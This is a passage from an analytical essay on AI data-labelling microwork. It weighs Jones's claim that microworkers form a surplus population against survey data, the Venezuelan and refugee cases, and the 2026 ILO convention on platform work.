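Other labelling work has changed too. Jones uses the chain from YSense through Appen to Google to show how clients hide, but that chain ended in 2024, when Appen lost its contract with Google. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 annotators, most of them generalists, and said it would hire many more specialists. Companies increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge answers that an untrained person could not.

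This is awkward for Jones, because a doctor who checks a model's medical advice in the evenings for a good fee does not belong to a surplus population. The client is paying for a scarce skill. An unemployed graduate who does similar work by the task, with no promise of more next week, fits Jones's description much better. If companies come to treat most experts like this, Jones will have been right that microwork was an early experiment, although the workers involved will have changed.

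It is harder to predict what will happen to the generalists they replace. If no new simple tasks appear, microwork as Jones described it will have been a passing stage, and its former workers will need another income. That would confirm what Jones says about grave work but refute the idea that microwork lasts. If the generalists move to new tasks on other sites at similar pay, Jones is right about both. Kauffman insists that "their labor is still needed", but the article doesn't include figures on how many found other work or what it pays. I don't expect the simple image labelling that fills much of Jones's chapter to last long.

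### Strikes, sabotage and basic income

Jones thinks that the economy cannot supply enough decent jobs, so turning microworkers into employees would not solve the problem on its own. Jones hopes for alliances between microworkers and other people who live without a regular wage. In the DigiLabour interview, Jones calls for a future "beyond the wage", with a basic income, more free time, and work and leisure shared equally.

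Jones leaves most of the tactics to the workers, but he suggested to Jacobin that they could deliberately do tasks badly, or that Facebook's moderators could stop work for a couple of weeks and let the site fill with pornography and violence. The moderators' strike is the more promising idea, because some requesters accept and pay for only the answer that most workers give. If three people answer each question, and one worker in ten gives an agreed wrong answer while the rest answer correctly, the wrong answer is accepted less than 3 per cent of the time. Each saboteur would be outvoted, and so unpaid, on 81 per cent of tasks. Half of the workforce would have to take part to spoil half of the answers, and Jones says that the sites are built to stop workers from finding each other.

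Jones told DigiLabour that microworkers have immense potential power because the largest technology companies depend on them. But if they belong to a surplus population, a company can replace those who strike, and the better they train its models, the less it needs them. They would have the most power in work that requires experience and has to continue every day, such as moderation, and the least in one-off labelling jobs.

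A basic income fits the diagnosis better because it does not depend on workers being hard to replace. Someone who can already pay the rent can refuse a task that pays two dollars an hour. Requesters would then have to pay more or turn to machines sooner. Jones would welcome either result if the income was enough to live on. The interviews do not cover how a country such as Kenya or Venezuela would pay for it, and a basic income in the rich countries alone would not help most of the world's microworkers.

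### The 2026 convention on platform work

Governments have meanwhile chosen a more conventional remedy. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) confirms that the treaty covers online work, including data labelling. The treaty also covers self-employed people, so a platform can't avoid it by calling its workers contractors.

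The convention does least for microworkers on pay. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that countries must guarantee the minimum wage only to platform workers in an employment relationship, and must merely consider it for everyone else. De Stefano, a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, still regards this as a clear step forward. The convention also requires countries to classify workers mainly by how they work and are paid, whatever their contract calls them. This could help people whose platform controls them closely, but would probably do less for someone who takes five-cent tasks from dozens of requesters.

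Its rules on rejected work might be more useful. When an automated system decides to withhold money owed to a worker or to close an account, the worker can ask for a review, and De Stefano argues that a person must be able to reverse the decision. This might cover software that refuses to pay workers whose answers differ from the majority's, but it would not obviously cover a requester who rejects the work by hand. A platform could also argue that no money was owed, because contracts such as Amazon's cancelled the obligation to pay once the requester rejected a task for good cause.

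Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) notes that the convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance. The United States voted against the convention, and the UK and Bangladesh abstained. The United States and the UK are among the main sources of demand for online work, and Bangladesh is one of the three countries that supply most of it.

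## Are microworkers really a surplus population?

Some microworkers clearly belong to a surplus population, but many do only if we define the term very broadly. Jones's most striking examples are people with hardly any other way to earn money: refugees, prisoners and Venezuelans whose economy had collapsed. But surveys have mostly found educated people, many of whom have another job.

### Camps and prisons

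Jones wrote about the refugees in an article for the news site Rest of World, *Refugees help power machine learning advances at Microsoft, Facebook, and Amazon* (2021). It opens with a woman in Dadaab, a huge refugee camp in Kenya, who walks to a hut full of computers to label videos, transcribe audio or show an algorithm photos of cats. The article gives no name, pay, platform or date, so she may be a composite rather than a real person. Jones also describes refugees, mostly Syrian, in the Shatila camp in Lebanon. They work at night to suit clients in other time zones, labelling houses, shops and cars in footage of cities. Jones suggests that the labels could help drones bomb the streets where these people used to live, but this is a guess, because Jones also says that nobody can tell what the work is for.

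Other sources confirm that some refugees have done work like this. In November 2018, Batha's *Mobile app pays refugees to boost artificial intelligence* reported that the non-profit REFUNITE was testing an app in Uganda that paid refugees to train algorithms on their phones. The journal Forced Migration Review describes a Somali refugee who grew up in Dadaab and became an online freelancer in 2018, though freelancing is not the same as microwork. Neither source provides much information about how many refugees do microwork or what they earn, and Jones admitted to DigiLabour that there is little recent information.

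The Finnish example is easier to check because Jones names the company, Vainu. The recruitment firm gave prisoners tasks it would otherwise have sent to Mechanical Turk, such as teaching an algorithm the different senses of the word "apple". Vainu paid the prison authority for each task, but Jones found no public record of how much the prisoners received.

Even with better records, these cases would give Jones only limited support. Prisoners are out of the labour market because a court imprisoned them, and people in camps often face legal limits on where they can live and work. Companies could use both groups as cheap labour even if jobs were plentiful.

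### Three quarters of what?

The Venezuelan case is much better documented, but Jones gets its best-known number wrong. Companies such as Tesla need people to label street images for driverless cars, and Jones writes that Venezuelans labelled more than 75 per cent "of this data" in 2018, which would mean one country produced most of the industry's labels.

The figure almost certainly comes from Schmidt (2019), but the finding in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* is narrower. Venezuelans made up about 75 per cent of Spare5's workforce throughout 2018, and their share at Hive Work rose from 55 to 75 per cent during the year. Other platforms with the same kind of clients had quite different workforces. Remotasks, which belongs to Scale AI, drew 31 per cent of its workers from each of the Philippines and India, and Playment drew all of its workers from India.

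Schmidt used a web traffic tool that showed which countries a site's visitors came from. He did not count workers or labels, so someone in Venezuela who refreshed an empty task list all day would have added to the country's share without labelling anything. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) correctly gives the 75 per cent as a share of the workforce at those two platforms. A later article, *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, also applies the figure to Scale AI, although Scale only started recruiting heavily in Venezuela in 2019.

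Still, this is the strongest of Jones's examples. Schmidt estimates that at least 200,000 Venezuelans were looking for work on Spare5 and Hive Work. Hyperinflation had ruined a well-educated middle class just as carmakers began to need huge numbers of labelled images. The three Venezuelans Schmidt interviewed earned between $20 and $50 a week and had come to depend on it, yet their families and neighbours thought them fairly well off.

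Oskarina Fuentes, whom MIT Technology Review interviewed, joined Appen for extra money while studying for a career in the oil industry. By the time she graduated, the salary in her job offer no longer covered basic living costs. She moved to Colombia, fell ill and began to work on Appen full time, where for a while she averaged $70 a week. By 2022 she earned only $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for withdrawing money. In *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025) she says that there have been fewer tasks every year. She is a good example of Marx's stagnant surplus population, people who work, but very irregularly and for very little.

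Venezuela's collapse was a national disaster, and it doesn't show that the whole world has too few jobs. Schmidt told MIT Technology Review that another country would probably take over Venezuela's role as crises arise elsewhere. If so, platforms can find cheap labour as long as some country with good internet access is in serious trouble, which is a weaker condition than the permanent global surplus Jones describes.

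### Accounts are not workers

Jones also relies on the number of people who have signed up to platforms. Besides Clickworker's 2 million users, Jones cites over 12 million at Zhubajie, a Chinese platform, and argues that such companies would be among the world's largest employers if their users counted as employees.

The number of accounts on these platforms overstates the number of workers, partly because many people have more than one account. Berg and colleagues found that almost half of the workers in their survey for the International Labour Organization had used more than one platform in the previous month, and 21 per cent had used at least three. Schmidt trusted web traffic more than the crowd sizes that companies claimed. In 2018 Figure Eight claimed 5 million workers, ten times as many as Mechanical Turk, but Mechanical Turk was about the 5,800th most visited website and Figure Eight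 about the 30,000th. Some of those visitors were clients, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Most users also work far fewer hours than an employee. If each of Clickworker's 2 million users worked an hour a week, together they would do as much work as 50,000 people with 40-hour jobs. That would still be a big company, but far smaller than Walmart, to which Jones compares these platforms.

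### What the surveys found

Three surveys give a better picture of who does the work. Berg and colleagues surveyed workers in 75 countries in 2015 and 2017 through five English-language platforms. Jones and Muldoon surveyed people in the UK in January 2022, with 510 on Prolific, 505 on Clickworker and 174 on Mechanical Turk. They also held long interviews with 17 workers. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) report a 2024 survey, conducted in Arabic, of Egyptians on Microworkers and Clickworker.

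| | World, 2015 and 2017 | UK, 2022 | Egypt, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete responses | 3,500 | 1,189 | 639 |
| Degree or similar qualification | 57% | over 60% | 70% |
| Dependence on the income | main income for 32% | no other paid work for 20% | 75% need it to pay their bills |
| Hours a week | 24.5 on average | 10 or fewer for 90% | 12.3 on average |

The surveys measured dependence differently, so the percentages in that row are not directly comparable. A person can also have a full-time job and still need the extra money. In Egypt, nearly half of the respondents had another job, and almost two thirds of those jobs were full-time. Three quarters of respondents needed platform income to pay their bills, so many must have needed it despite having another job. In the UK, according to the University of Exeter, half had full-time work and another 29 per cent had part-time or casual work.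 One in three did microwork for an hour a week or less.

Microworkers' high levels of education are consistent with Jones's argument, since he describes many of them as educated people "cut adrift" from formal employment. Egyptian microworkers seem to fit that description fairly well. Of the respondents there, 83 per cent said financial necessity was their main reason for doing the work, and only 12 per cent had another job that employers usually regard as highly skilled.

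The Egyptians earned an average of $59 a month from platforms, well under half the minimum wage. Their hourly pay of $1.22 was slightly above the national average, so the low monthly total came from short hours. Raymond and colleagues contrast the hourly figure with $4.43 in developing countries in the earlier survey. This comparison is misleading because $4.43 was the average for workers everywhere, including rich countries, and left out unpaid time. Berg and colleagues reported $1.33 an hour for Africa with unpaid time included, which is close to what the Egyptians earned.

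None of the three surveys is a representative sample of the world's data labellers. Only 8 per cent of the workers in Berg and colleagues' survey did tasks associated with training AI, and 43 per cent of the UK sample came from Prolific, where people mostly fill in questionnaires. The Egyptian survey comes closer, since 385 of its respondents had worked on a Microsoft platform for improving machine learning systems. All three leave out the camps, the prisons and the Chinese labelling offices, where Jones's argument might look stronger. But frequent users are more likely to see a survey, so the results may overstate how much the typical user depends on the work.

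Some data workers outside the open platforms have something like a regular job and then lose it. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 Kenyans lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with Sama. WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, surveyed data workers during the layoffs and received 57 responses, mostly from graduates. Nine out of ten respondents were worried about their future. With so few responses, all collected during layoffs, the survey is weak evidence about Kenyan data workers in general. But workers who are hired for a client's contract and dismissed when it ends resemble Marx's floating form more than his stagnant one.

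Muldoon and Apostolidis (2023), in *‘Neither work nor leisure’*, used the UK data to ask why people do such badly paid work, and found that most were satisfied or highly satisfied with it. In interviews, people said that microwork gave them some control over their time and a sense of being good at something, but they also described experiences that undermined both. Many didn't think of it as real work. They did it to relax or pass the time, and spent the money on entertainment.

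Microworkers' satisfaction alone does not refute Jones, because Marx's categories depend on how people earn a living, not how they feel about it. But Jones also writes that automation has pushed workers "to the edge of survival", which does not describe someone who answers questionnaires in front of the television to pay for a cinema ticket.

### Does subemployment leave anyone out?

Jones would probably reply that having to top up a poor wage is what subemployment means. Someone who labels pictures every evening because their full-time wage doesn't cover the rent has a job that fails to support them.

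This is a reasonable reply, but the category needs a limit. Microwork is always insecure, so if one insecure source of income is enough to make a person subemployed, every microworker is subemployed by definition, even a well-paid lawyer who fills in surveys on the train. Jones's claim would then be true whatever researchers found about microworkers, and we would learn nothing about them from it.

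A better test would look at a person's whole income and ask whether they would give up microwork if they could get enough hours at decent pay elsewhere. The worker who can't cover the rent probably would, while the lawyer already has such a job and does the surveys anyway. When Berg and colleagues asked something close to this, more than 60 per cent of respondents wanted more work that was not crowdwork, and 41 per cent were actively looking for it. So roughly half may have been short of ordinary work. The true share could be lower, since people with good jobs may also want more money, or higher, since some people have given up looking. For example, 13 per cent of the women said they did crowdwork because caring for others meant they could only work from home.

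In the UK the share is probably smaller. At the typical rate there, an hour of microwork a week brings in less than £4, too little to make up for a wage that doesn't cover the rent. The University of Exeter also notes that people from low-income backgrounds were the most likely to regard the money as essential. Jones's description fits them and most of the Egyptians, but not microworkers as a whole.

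### Needed but replaceable

Cowan and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even to the poorest microworkers. They argue that calling people superfluous helps to devalue their work and makes other workers less likely to see them as allies. They also regard this labour as integral to profit.

The objection is serious for Jones, who argues both that microworkers are surplus and that the world's largest companies depend on them. Jones describes them in the extract as "outside of the economy proper", but told DigiLabour that the global South is "the motor of platform capitalism". The second description seems more accurate. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) call microwork a structural component of how companies produce AI. They found that people on microwork platforms prepare data for AI systems, check the results and sometimes do work that customers believe a machine is doing.

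Jones could answer Cowan and colleagues' objection with Marx, who saw no contradiction in being both exploited and surplus. Marx illustrated the stagnant surplus population with home workers, who made goods that their employers sold at a profit. When Cowan and colleagues summarise Marx's categories, they list floating, "relative" and latent surplus populations and leave out the stagnant one. Yet they use much the same kind of home work as an example of labour that belongs to capitalism, so they are closer to Marx than their objection suggests.

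A company can need the work without needing any particular worker. Suppose a platform has enough tasks for 1,000 people at a quiet hour and 10,000 at a busy one, while 50,000 people are logged in looking for work. The clients may depend on the labels these workers produce, but even at the busiest hour four out of five people get no work. Schmidt describes real platforms in similar terms, as relying on an oversupply of workers to meet sudden peaks in demand. Jones can therefore still call microworkers a surplus, but has to give up the idea that they are outside the economy.

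Azhar's *The Conditions of the Global Digital Working Class*, an article in the journal tripleC, draws on Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, to reach a similar view. In the 1840s Engels described poor Irish immigrants as a reserve army for British employers, because they would accept the lowest wages. Azhar argues that platforms create the same competition globally, and that surplus workers accept insecure tasks because they have so little bargaining power. This is not independent support for Jones, since much of Azhar's evidence comes from the survey by Berg and colleagues.

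Schmidt's interviews provide a small test of the idea. Two women in Brazil and Italy had worked on Spare5 before large numbers of Venezuelans joined. They said that the pay for some tasks then fell from 5 cents to 2 and that fewer tasks were available. One woman's earnings fell from $100 a week to $50. This is what Engels would have predicted, though two people are not much evidence.

None of this addresses the complaint that the word "surplus" itself does harm. It is hard to see how the word could lower pay on Clickworker, where few clients will have come across the theory. The platforms' own vocabulary is more likely to do harm. Prolific calls its workers "participants" and their pay "rewards", and Muldoon and Apostolidis think that campaigners will have to teach microworkers to expect any rights.

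Jones and Muldoon want microworkers to have some of those rights. Besides payment for time spent searching, they propose ratings for clients, a right to collective bargaining and a "Fair Microwork Charter" that would set out good practice. Collective bargaining is useful only to people whose work somebody needs, so proposing it fits badly with Jones's description of microworkers as the system's "castoffs".
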